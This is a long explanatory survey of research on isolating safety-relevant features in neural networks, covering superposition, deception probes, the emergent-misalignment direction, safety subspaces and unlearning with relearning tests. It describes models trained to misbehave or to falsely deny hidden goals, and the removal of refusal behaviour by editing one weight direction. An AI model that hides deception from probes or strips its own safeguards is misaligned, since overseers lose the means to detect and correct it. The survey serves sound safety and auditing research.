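# Training a neural network to keep safety-relevant features in isolated subspaces

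## What does it mean to isolate a feature, and why try?

Feature isolation is a family of training methods that try to confine a chosen piece of a neural network's knowledge or behaviour to a known part of the network. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers adjusted automatically during training; a large language model has billions. Ordinary training spreads what the model learns across weights that serve many purposes at once, so a developer worried about one ability, such as helping to make a pathogen, or one tendency, such as misleading users, has no single part to inspect or remove.

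### Activations, features and directions

When a model processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers called its activations. Most language models are transformers, in which every layer reads from and adds to one shared list for each token (a word or part of a word). Researchers call this list the residual stream, and *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) follows earlier work in treating it as the transformer's central communication channel. A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, which is why much of this subject uses geometry.

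A feature is a property of the input or of the model's plan that the activations encode, such as a topic, a tone or an intent to mislead. The usual working assumption is that each feature has its own direction in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) writes an activation as a sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and xᵢ is its strength on the current input. The best-known evidence comes from arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as it would if one direction encoded gender. A subspace is a set of directions, and can be as small as a single direction. Some features need more, and a circular property such as hue needs at least two.

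Ordinary training doesn't specify which direction should represent a feature. It uses gradient descent, which measures the model's error on a batch of examples (the loss), calculates which small change to each weight would reduce that error, makes the changes and repeats with another batch. The loss depends only on the model's outputs. Elhage and colleagues show with word vectors that this allows many internal arrangements. Applying any invertible linear transformation to the vectors, and its inverse to the weights that follow, gives an identical model with its features in different places. There is less freedom inside a layer, where a nonlinear function acts on each number separately and makes features more likely to line up with single neurons. Where a feature ends up therefore depends on the starting weights and the data, which makes it harder to find in the finished network. But if many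 arrangements give the same outputs, a small extra pressure during training might select a convenient one without reducing performance much.

### More features than dimensions

A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. In superposition, a network uses these extra directions to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in a very small network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a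 regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, a cosine of about 0.31, so activity in one feature also appears as faint activity in its neighbours. This interference does little harm as long as the features seldom occur together.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, says that frequent and important features tend to get cleaner directions, while packing rare ones together does less harm. Hazardous knowledge makes up a small share of ordinary text, so by that rule it should be packed in with other features, which would make it hard to remove without affecting them.

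There is evidence of crowding at full scale too. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) examined four families of open models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters, measuring the overlap between the vectors that the final layer uses for different tokens. The mean squared cosine falls roughly as one over the model's width, which is about what geometry predicts when many vectors spread out as evenly as they can. At a width of 4,096, a typical cosine would be near 1/64, or 0.016. Tokens are a stand-in for features here, though, and a feature as abstract as deception may overlap with others quite differently.

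Some researchers now doubt how much superposition explains. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its classic examples, and estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. So a network can have readable neurons without keeping any feature in one place.

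### What an overlap costs

Steering means changing activations while the model runs to strengthen or weaken a feature. Ablation means deleting or zeroing a part of the network or a direction in its activations. A probe is a classifier trained on activations to detect a feature. The simplest kind, the linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the residual stream at one layer and turns it into a probability. Auditing means examining a model to establish whether it has a capability or tendency. Probes are one tool for this. Individual neurons are another, and Shone and Dunlap (2026) used them in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models.

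All of these suffer when directions overlap, and two dimensions are enough to see by how much. Let u = (1, 0) be the direction for deception and v = (0.6, 0.8) the direction for writing fiction. Both have length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.6. To remove deception from an activation z, one subtracts the part of z that lies along u, which Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, write as

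z′ = z − (z·u)u.

Applying this to v gives (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8). The operation was meant to remove deception, but it also reduced the squared length of the fiction direction by 36%, from 1 to 0.64. In general, a direction with cosine c to the deleted one keeps 1 − c² of its squared length. It loses nothing at cosine 0 and about 0.026% at cosine 0.016.

The overlap of 0.6 affects both steering and detection. Adding one unit of u raises the reading along v by 0.6, and pure fiction at strength 1 gives a reading of 0.6 on a detector that measures along u. Elhage and colleagues warn that someone who checks whether an activation resembles those from known cases of deception may get a positive result from an unrelated feature. Fiction is a realistic example, since Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that earlier deception probes often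 flagged fiction writing and role-play.

Overlaps of this size probably have a different cause from those of 0.016. Crowding produces many tiny overlaps between unrelated features, and training could remove them from a few directions without much loss. A cosine of 0.6 more likely reflects something the two features share. If training forces such a pair apart, the model must either learn the shared part twice or lose it from one of the features. Cloud and colleagues use biology as their example of entangled capabilities, since general biological knowledge includes much of what someone would need to make a weapon. They concede that removing one capability may necessarily damage others entangled with it, and hope only for a better trade-off than other methods achieve.

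### Isolated where, and how strictly?

"Isolated" can refer to a place in activation space or to a set of weights. Fraser and Wielopolski work with activations, adding terms to the loss that pull examples of a concept towards a direction fixed beforehand. So far they have done this in a tiny network that reproduces colours. Cloud and colleagues work with weights, using a method called gradient routing that lets chosen training examples update only chosen parts of the network. Developers can also hold a feature in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they can train and remove separately from the main model.

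Projecting a direction out of the activations leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone with a copy of the model can turn the projection off. Deleted weights stay deleted after the model is released, although an attacker can still retrain the remaining ones. But a separate block of weights may write to directions that other features also use, in which case the separation does little to help an auditor who reads the residual stream. A feature is isolated in both the weights and the activations only when a known set of weights does all the writing to a known set of dimensions and writes nowhere else.

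Whichever meaning applies, isolation is complete when the feature is encoded only in its assigned place, and exclusive when that place encodes only that feature. It can fail in either respect. Deception and fiction overlap at cosine 0.6, so their isolation is not exclusive. Isolation would be incomplete if, for example, the model wrote deception at strength 1 along u and again at strength 0.5 along a third direction, perpendicular to both u and v. Projecting out u would leave the weaker copy, which later layers could read and amplify.

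Steering to strengthen a feature requires the least isolation. Pushing on one copy may be enough to change the behaviour, and an operator who notices side effects can push less hard. Steering to suppress a feature is reliable only if the isolation is complete. Ablation needs isolation that is both complete, so that the feature is really gone, and exclusive, so that the rest of the model still works. Fraser and Wielopolski found that ablation needed exclusiveness in practice. They could suppress a colour at run time along a direction that other colours could share, but zeroing the weights damaged the model's handling of another colour until they reserved the dimension.

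The kind of isolation an audit needs depends on the verdict. An auditor who treats activity in the assigned subspace as a sign of deception needs exclusive isolation, because otherwise harmless uses such as writing fiction can set off false alarms. Clearing a model because the subspace stays inactive requires complete isolation, which is much harder to establish because it is a claim about the entire rest of the network.

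It is not clear that deception is a single feature that can be isolated. Natarajan and colleagues trained linear probes on the open model Gemma 2 9B, using contrasting instructions for different kinds of deceit, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a random deceptive response ranks above a random honest one, where 0.5 is guessing. Across ten test sets, a generic probe averaged 0.689 and the best single probe averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each test set in hindsight raised the average to 0.797.

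More powerful detectors do far better. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on 163,016 transcripts to read activations across six layers and many tokens. They tested this probe on two models that give the same denial of a hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely, and it separated them with an AUC of 99.5%. The activations clearly carry the information. But because the probe draws on so many layers and tokens, its success is not evidence that the feature occupies one small place, and detecting a lie does not by itself remove a model's capacity to lie.

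### The case for reserving a place in advance

Elhage and colleagues wanted a way to be confident that a model will never "deliberately deceive", and thought a complete list of its features was the most promising route. Isolating a few features is a much less ambitious goal. Cloud and colleagues argue that controlling the few properties that matter most for safety, including dangerous knowledge and the ability to deceive, might be enough for significant guarantees, without a full understanding of the network. They propose reserving a place for those properties before training starts and leaving the rest of the network unconstrained.

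Fraser and Wielopolski give four reasons for isolating features early. Networks lose plasticity in the first part of training, so structure that forms then is hard to reshape later. Related concepts cluster on their own, so fixing a few labelled examples in one spot may draw similar material there. Researchers can remove a concept from a known, separable location without having to work out the geometry that training produced. Finally, few features matter for safety. An earlier search of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet found millions of features, of which only a small subset concerned safety.

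The geometry partly supports that last reason. If the mean squared overlap between features is inversely proportional to width, reserving 10 of 4,096 dimensions would increase the overlap among the other features by about 0.25%. This estimate assumes that ten dimensions are enough and that the reserved features share little with the rest, and neither assumption is safe for deception or biology.

Data filtering and unlearning are more direct routes to the same goal. Data filtering leaves the unwanted data out of training. It depends on finding all the relevant data, and Cloud and colleagues point out that labels rarely cover everything from which a harmful capability can arise. Unlearning changes an already trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or abilities. It uses a forget set, the data whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, the data on which the model must still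 perform well. Unlearning has to work with however training happened to arrange the knowledge inside the model. A common check on removal is the relearning test, which retrains the model on some of the removed data to see how fast the ability returns.

The main worry about reserving a subspace for a feature is that the model may also encode the feature elsewhere. A loss term that draws deception towards one direction does not prevent gradient descent from also encoding it along another if that lowers the error. In a transformer, the residual stream can carry information past the layer where the constraint applies, and Fraser and Wielopolski list this bypass as an open problem. They also cite earlier work in which networks routed around the parts that researchers had ablated.

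Another worry is that, even if the isolation were perfect, an attacker could learn where the feature is located. Fraser and Wielopolski point to experiments by Andy Arditi and colleagues, who removed safety behaviour from language models by editing the weights along a single direction, with negligible loss of performance elsewhere. An attacker who knew the location could delete the feature if it were a safeguard, or amplify it if it were a dangerous ability still present in the model. Deleting a dangerous ability before release would prevent attackers from amplifying it, but Fraser and Wielopolski suspect that a tidy geometry could still help them, because unusually small activations on certain inputs might reveal which ability had been removed.

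## Do ordinary models already keep these features apart?

Isolating a feature during training is worthwhile only if ordinary training would leave it scattered, which may not be true of some safety-relevant features. In models not trained to isolate features, researchers have found single directions that switch broad misbehaviour on and off, and single neurons whose function can be described in a short phrase. Yet a careful search for a part of the network that handles only safety found none. These results conflict less than they seem to, because someone can control a behaviour from one part of a network even if the model encodes it in another.

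### One direction for misalignment

The best evidence for separation comes from emergent misalignment. When developers fine-tune a model (train a finished model further on a smaller dataset) on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, the model starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects too. One group of researchers produced this effect by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 48 layers, on bad medical advice. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 18.8% of the time. An answer counted as misaligned if another model, GPT-4o, scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, a threshold meant to exclude gibberish.

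To find a misalignment direction, the researchers collected aligned and misaligned answers, averaged the residual stream over the answer tokens in each set, and subtracted the aligned average from the misaligned one. This gave one vector per layer. They then added a vector at a single layer of the ordinary chat model, which had never been trained on the bad advice. Adding it at a middle layer caused as many as 50% of the model's answers to be misaligned.

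Ablation also worked. A second medical fine-tune, built with only nine very small adapters, gave misaligned answers 11.25% of the time. Projecting out each layer's own vector reduced that to 0%, and using a single vector for all layers reduced it to 1%. Projecting out the same vector also cut misaligned answers from 20.2% to 4.5% in a model fine-tuned on reckless advice about extreme sports with 336 larger adapters. Because the two fine-tunes had different data and different adapters, the most likely explanation is that the chat model already had this direction and both learned to shift activations along it. Shone and Dunlap report a similar result for neurons. In their test models, which included emergently misaligned ones, fine-tuning mostly repurposed existing neuron functions.

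Still, 4.5% is more than a fifth of 20.2%, and the researchers warn that a single direction doesn't fully explain the misalignment. Their clearest evidence is a model with one rank-1 adapter, which computes one number from the activations and adds a fixed vector, multiplied by that number, to the residual stream. This was enough to cause emergent misalignment, but the adapter's vector had a cosine of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction at the same layer. Two random directions in 5,120 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.014, so the two vectors were close to unrelated. A detector measuring along the known direction would have picked up 4% of what the adapter added.

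The researchers tried several ways of removing the overlap at layer 24. Deleting the known direction from the adapter's own vector reduced misalignment by only 30%, so most of the adapter's effect did not depend on its direct overlap with that direction. Deleting the direction from the whole residual stream at that layer reduced misalignment by 76%, and deleting it at every layer reduced misalignment by 98%. One explanation is that later layers turn the adapter's signal into something closer to the known direction. Steering with each vector separately supports this, since the resulting changes in later layers had a cosine similarity of 0.42. If so, the model has a common late representation of misalignment and more than one way of reaching it, and monitoring the known direction at a single layer may miss the behaviour.

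It is also unclear how much else the direction encodes. The researchers extracted separate vectors for sexist, medical and financial misbehaviour, and could use the sexism vector to make every misaligned answer sexist. These vectors had cosines of 0.65 to 0.95 with the general misalignment direction. By the 1 − c² rule, deleting that direction would leave about 58% of the squared length of a vector with a cosine of 0.65, and about 10% for a cosine of 0.95. The researchers suspect that the narrower vectors mix general misalignment with an ordinary topic such as gender. If so, the model may have no separate "sexism" feature to isolate.

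### A neuron with one job

The neuron findings of late 2026 make a broader claim for separation because they concern every neuron in a model, not one chosen behaviour. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata argues that many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things gained those responses by association. For example, one that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what one counts as a single thing.

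In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give firmer numbers for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many blocks of neurons. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen blocks raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either one role or one that mattered far more than the others. Given a short written description of a neuron, a judge model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. They acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles. Research from outside their company gives similar evidence. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that researchers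 train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features, because they believed the neurons themselves were too tangled to use.

None of this means that a feature has its own neuron. Each neuron i adds its activation aᵢ times one fixed vector vᵢ to the residual stream, so a layer's neurons together add

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

A feature can be spread over many terms of this sum even when each term is easy to describe. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" both when the prompt asks about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's role is clear, but it holds neither fact, because something else in the network has to recognise the tool or the Gospel first. Zeroing it would probably weaken both answers without erasing the knowledge behind either. In the terms used for isolation, the neuron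 is neither a complete nor an exclusive location for what the model knows about password cracking.

Shone and Dunlap found that the many neurons behind a fact mostly represent concepts related to it, so an auditor can interpret them even though they are scattered. This helps less with removing dangerous knowledge, because the pieces of a dangerous recipe might each be harmless and useful elsewhere, as the "John" neuron is.

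The scattering doesn't obviously shrink as models grow, either. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (posted by inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed on each token to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 models, the share needed fell with size, from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest has 36 times as many neurons. This isn't direct evidence that any one feature is spread more widely, since a larger model may use more features per token, but anyone trying to collect all the neurons behind a capability has more candidates to check. The post also found that the model Tigges and colleagues studied keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%, once one counts a block that their test left untouched.

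Single neurons do better at steering than at detection. In the open models that Shone and Dunlap tested, neurons changed behaviour about as well as trained steering methods. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is roughly what we would expect if each neuron held part of a feature. Changing one part can be enough to change an answer, but a detector that reads only one part will miss cases that show up in the others.

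### The search for a safety subspace

Several defences assume that safety has its own directions in a model's weights. They look for the directions in which safety training changed the weights, then protect them when someone fine-tunes the model later. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this assumption on five open models from the Llama and Qwen families with up to 7 billion parameters.

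They began by subtracting a base model's weights from those of its aligned version, which had been trained to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Singular value decomposition ranks the directions in this difference by how much of the change they account for, and the top k directions formed the candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the aligned model twice, once on maths problems and once on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each weight change that lay inside the subspace. The share of the change that fell inside was the same for both, and about the same as for a random subspace of equal size. If the subspace were specific to safety, the share should have been larger for harmful training than for maths.

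The top directions had a larger effect than random ones in both harmful and maths fine-tuning. In Llama 2 7B, harmful fine-tuning raised the model's harmfulness from 1.74 to 3.41 on a five-point scale. Keeping only the part of the update in the top half of the directions preserved 52% of that rise, compared with 21–25% for random halves. For maths, the top half preserved 60% of the gain in accuracy, compared with 50% for random halves. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any update along the top directions has a large effect. That seems mostly right, but in this model the advantage over random directions was larger for harm than for maths, so there may be some weak specialisation.

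They also tested the defence itself by fine-tuning models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful answers, then deleting the part of the resulting change that lay in the candidate subspace. Harmfulness fell at about the same rate as when they deleted random directions, and maths accuracy fell faster. Restricting the deletion to single layers of one model did no better.

The true safety subspace might have been some other set of directions, so the team compared the weight changes directly. They measured the overlap between two subspaces by summing the squared cosines between the axes of one and the axes of the other, then dividing by the dimension of the smaller. The result is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when one contains the other. Alignment makes a model safer and harmful fine-tuning makes it less safe, so if safety has its own subspace, their weight changes should overlap there.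 But the largest overlap was between harmful fine-tuning and maths fine-tuning. This may be partly because those two started from the same aligned model, while the alignment change started from the base model. The shared starting point can't fully explain the result, though, because in models the team had tuned for safety alone, the largest overlap was between maths fine-tuning and the safety tuning.

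In the last experiment, the team ran maths problems and two sets of harmful prompts through the models and compared the subspaces that the activations spanned. The two harmful sets did not reliably overlap more with each other than with maths. From this and the weight results, the team concluded that safety is not linearly separable. The activation experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because the overlap measure depends only on which directions the activations span, not on where along them they lie. If every harmful prompt gave an activation of +1 along some direction and every harmless one gave −1, the two sets would span the same line and their overlap would be 1, yet a linear probe would separate them perfectly. The experiment rules out a large region of activation space that only harmful prompts use, but it could miss a single direction along which harmful and harmless prompts differ,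 like the one for misalignment.

Ponkshe and colleagues accept that such directions exist. They distinguish local control, where a direction at some layer of a given model strongly affects refusals, from a subspace that is specific to safety and stays the same when the model is trained further. The misalignment direction passes part of this stricter test, because it kept most of its effect across fine-tunes with different data, but nobody has shown that it is specific to safety. Ponkshe and colleagues also tested only linear subspaces, and a network may encode some concepts in non-linear ways that no projection can capture.

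### Why control does not reveal location

Researchers often support a claim about where a model stores a feature by editing that location and showing that the behaviour changes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) showed that such an edit can prove little about location. The paper used causal tracing to locate 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly. Causal tracing adds noise to the name in a prompt so that the model can no longer produce the answer, then restores the original activations at a few layers to measure how much of the answer's probability returns. With the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", for instance, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

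They then overwrote each fact with a false one using ROME, an editing method that makes a small change to one layer's weights. If tracing showed where to edit, the edits should have worked best at the layers where it had found the fact. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

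ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, which may have left little for tracing to explain. They also repeated the test with other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact, which is the goal closest to ablation. In those tests, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that a later or earlier edit can override what a layer has stored: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The evidence covers short factual sentences in small, old models.

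Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same gap for truthfulness, a feature much closer to deception. They studied Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Earlier work had used probes to pick out 16 heads that seemed to encode truthfulness, and had made the model more truthful by adding a fixed vector to each. Wang and Veitch repeated this and found that editing the 16 chosen heads worked far better than editing random ones. Most researchers would have taken that as strong evidence that truthfulness is localized in those heads.

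The advantage disappeared when they trained the best possible edit for each set of heads instead of computing a vector from the activations. Sixteen random heads then often did as well as the chosen ones, and both sets worked almost as well as fine-tuning the attention output weights throughout the model. When they tried 24 heads one at a time, five were each sufficient alone, and none of those five had scored well on the probes.

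Suppose the later layers set how truthful the output is by computing w·z, where z is the activation and w is the direction they read. Adding δ to z changes the result by w·δ. So editing any component that can write along w can control the behaviour, even if that component never affects it otherwise. Successful steering therefore shows that a component can affect what later layers read, but not whether the model normally uses it to control the behaviour.

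Ablation comes closer, but it can also mislead. Suppose the model behaves deceptively whenever w·z exceeds 1, and two components each contribute 1.2 to w·z. Zeroing either one leaves 1.2, so the behaviour continues, and an experimenter who removes them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. The experimenter has to remove both to locate the feature. Ablation can also wrongly implicate a component in deception, because zeroing one that supplies a general ability, such as following a question, stops deceptive answers along with everything else.

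### What is left for training pressure

Ordinary training already seems to largely isolate a broad disposition such as emergent misalignment. Different fine-tunes converge on a shared direction, and deleting it removes most of the bad behaviour. A training method would still have to prevent misalignment that arises by other means, as it did with the single adapter, and keep useful features off the shared direction. The method could start from that direction, and some researchers penalise such misalignment features during fine-tuning. However, this evidence comes from misbehaviour that researchers deliberately put into one model. A model that learned to deceive over a long course of training might encode deception in a way that is harder to isolate.

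Knowledge probably needs more help from training to be kept separate. Facts are spread over many neurons that also encode other facts, even when they are easy to read from those neurons. Training would have to change how the model stores them. How hard this is depends on how much of the sharing is an accident of training and how much reflects real overlap between subjects, such as dangerous and ordinary biology.

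Wang and Veitch could steer from random heads, so successful steering from the assigned part of a network is not enough to show that a method has isolated a feature there. A convincing test would delete that part, check that the ability is gone and that other abilities remain, and repeat the deletion with random parts of the same size for comparison.

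## Can a feature be removed after the model is trained?

If developers could reliably remove a feature from a finished model, they would have much less reason to isolate it during training. Removing it afterward, called unlearning, takes far less computation than training a new model, and developers can use it on problems they discover late. Current methods stop models from giving most unwanted answers. But when researchers retrain an unlearned model on some of the facts it was meant to forget, it usually recovers most of the others too, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

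### Two ways to make a model forget

Most unlearning methods continue training with a loss that has two parts:

L = L_forget + αL_retain

The forget loss disrupts the model on the forget set, the retain loss preserves its behaviour on the retain set, and α sets the balance between them.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) disrupts the activations. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced the approach together with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber threats, which stand in for more dangerous knowledge. RMU keeps a frozen copy of the model and picks one layer and a random vector u of length 1. For every token t in the forget set, it penalises the distance between the activation h(t) at that layer and a fixed point c·u:

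L_forget = Σ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

For every token in the retain set, it penalises the distance from the frozen copy's activation h₀(t):

L_retain = Σ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

The number c sets how far away the point is. According to *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024), unlearning can work well when c is larger than the length of the model's original activations on forget text. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) explains that if every forget token reaches the same point, the later layers receive the same input whatever the question was, so the model has to answer all the questions the same way.

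Li and colleagues report results for a version called CUT, which replaces the random vector with the difference between the activations for "You are a novice at…" and "You are an expert at…". In Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, CUT lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, although the model lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology. Linear probes on the activations did little better than chance. In a larger model, an automated search needed fewer than 50 steps to find a prompt that extracted one hazardous answer before unlearning, but failed to find one in 2,500 steps afterward. Li and colleagues took these results as evidence that CUT had done more than hide the knowledge.

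MaxEnt disrupts the outputs instead. It comes from Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, who wanted to remove private and copyrighted text. At each position in a forget text, the model assigns a probability pᵢ to each of the K tokens in its vocabulary. MaxEnt penalises the distance of these probabilities from a uniform distribution:

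L_forget = Σpᵢ log(K·pᵢ)

This is zero when every token is equally likely and log K when the model gives one token all the probability. The retain loss is either the ordinary prediction loss on retain text or a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions.

An older method, gradient ascent, maximises the prediction loss on the forget set. That loss has no upper limit, so training has no natural stopping point and can ruin the model. Yuan and colleagues also object that the method's goal is poorly defined. Gradient ascent is supposed to imitate a model that never saw the forget data, but nobody knows how such a model would answer. When they examined one, a judge model classified 74% of its answers to the forget questions as plausible but invented. Training the model to make uniform predictions instead gives it a known target.

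Neither RMU nor MaxEnt measures whether the knowledge is still in the weights. The RMU loss depends on the activations at one layer, and Li and colleagues updated only the weights of that layer and the two before it, so whatever the other layers stored about weapons remained. The MaxEnt loss can be minimized by changing only the weights near the output. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) makes a similar argument with information theory. Changing the final part of a model can remove almost all the information from its outputs without changing the amount in its hidden activations, which depends only on the earlier part.

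### Hidden or removed?

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines a fact as removed when the weights after unlearning contain no information about it. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning removes this fact, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way from those that would have resulted if it had been founded in 1949 and the training data had said so. Formally, I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where Y is the correct answer, θ the trained weights, U(θ) the weights after unlearning, and I the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

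Checking this directly would mean training many models on altered facts, so Deeb and Roger approximated it with a relearning test. In an ordinary relearning test, a model that can answer questions about the removed facts after being retrained on them may have recovered old knowledge or learned the facts again. To rule out the second explanation, they chose facts that give almost no clue to one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They unlearned all the facts, retrained the model on four-fifths of them (T) and tested it on the remaining fifth (V). Any large gain on V had to come from information still in the weights.

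They applied this test to Llama 3 8B after three kinds of unlearning: RMU, gradient ascent combined with a retain loss, and training on wrong answers. They counted only runs in which accuracy on other subjects fell by at most 5%. For facts that the model had learned in its original training, retraining on T brought accuracy on V back to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining. This ratio somewhat overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% on four-choice questions, 88% of that would be 52.8%, which is 79% of the original's margin over chance. Still, most of the knowledge had survived. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on retained subjects fell to 25%, accuracy on the forgotten dates was still high after retraining.

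Two further experiments support this reading. In one, a model with no earlier training on a set of invented birthdays scored at most 31.2% on V after training on T, so training on T did not teach the answers to V. In the other, Deeb and Roger deliberately hid knowledge by teaching a model birthdays through the first half of its layers and then unlearning some of them through the second half only. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%.

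Facts that a model had learned only in fine-tuning were an exception, with recovery below 35% for two of the three methods, though still high for RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model superficially and is easier to undo. If so, tests on invented facts taught by fine-tuning, including the benchmark of fictional authors that Yuan and colleagues used, may make unlearning look more durable than it is.

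The test can show that knowledge survived, but it cannot prove that knowledge is gone, because retraining on T might reveal nothing about V if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model. The test also does not suit general abilities such as programming, which nobody can divide into independent facts.

Newer work mostly agrees with Deeb and Roger. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, ran the same kind of test on Llama 3.1 8B. RMU reduced accuracy on cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 28.7%, and retraining on T returned it to 54.6%. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, found that after a single round of unlearning, retraining restored most of the lost accuracy. Retraining on unrelated data also restored some of it, but more slowly. They searched many combinations of methods and settings and found one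 case in which a model seemed to lose the target knowledge permanently without wider damage.

Some methods slow recovery. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested Zephyr-7B after unlearning with negative preference optimisation (NPO), a more stable relative of gradient ascent. Accuracy on hazardous biology rose from 26% to 63% after retraining on 60 samples, but only to 36% when the unlearning had included a term designed to resist relearning. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) introduces a method that slows recovery more than its rivals do, under both retraining and steering. Recovery still occurred with every method it compares when the retraining or steering was strong enough, and the paper claims only "increased resistance to recovery".

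It may be possible to estimate, without retraining a model, how much retraining would restore the removed knowledge. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) scores how accessible that knowledge remains in an unlearned model. Across models, the score had a rank correlation of −0.70 with the number of retraining steps needed for recovery. But it barely predicted which facts would return, so an auditor could use it to compare models but not to certify that a particular fact is gone.

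### Why hiding is cheaper than erasing

A small calculation shows why gradient descent tends to hide knowledge. Suppose a model stores 1,000 facts with strengths kᵢ, and one shared weight g scales them all, so that the output for fact i is g·kᵢ. All the strengths and g start at 1. Unlearning tries to minimise the sum of the squared outputs, Σ(g·kᵢ)². The gradient with respect to g is 2gΣkᵢ², which starts at 2,000, while the gradient with respect to each kᵢ is 2g²kᵢ, which starts at 2. If gradient descent takes small steps, g falls to zero while each kᵢ falls only to about 0.9995. The loss and all the gradients are then zero, so further unlearning doesn't change the stored facts. If the model is then retrained on 800 of the facts, g returns to nearly 1, and the other 200 come back at about 99.9% of their original strength.

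Something similar seems to happen in real networks, though they are far more complicated. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes "spurious unlearning neurons", which come to suppress the target knowledge during unlearning but leave it intact. RMU could easily produce this kind of suppression. It trains some layers to move the activations for hazardous text to one point and leave those for other text alone, so the layers have to distinguish the two kinds of text. Retraining on a few hazardous facts can undo that distinction for all hazardous text.

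Xiao and colleagues offer a more general explanation. They ranked the directions in activation space by how much the activations for forget text vary along them. Unlearning mostly changed the few directions with the most variation, which many examples share, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of those changes. In their simplified theory, the share of a change that n steps of retraining reverse is about

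1 − exp(−aσ²n)

where σ² is the variance along the direction and a is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance therefore takes a hundred times as many steps to recover.

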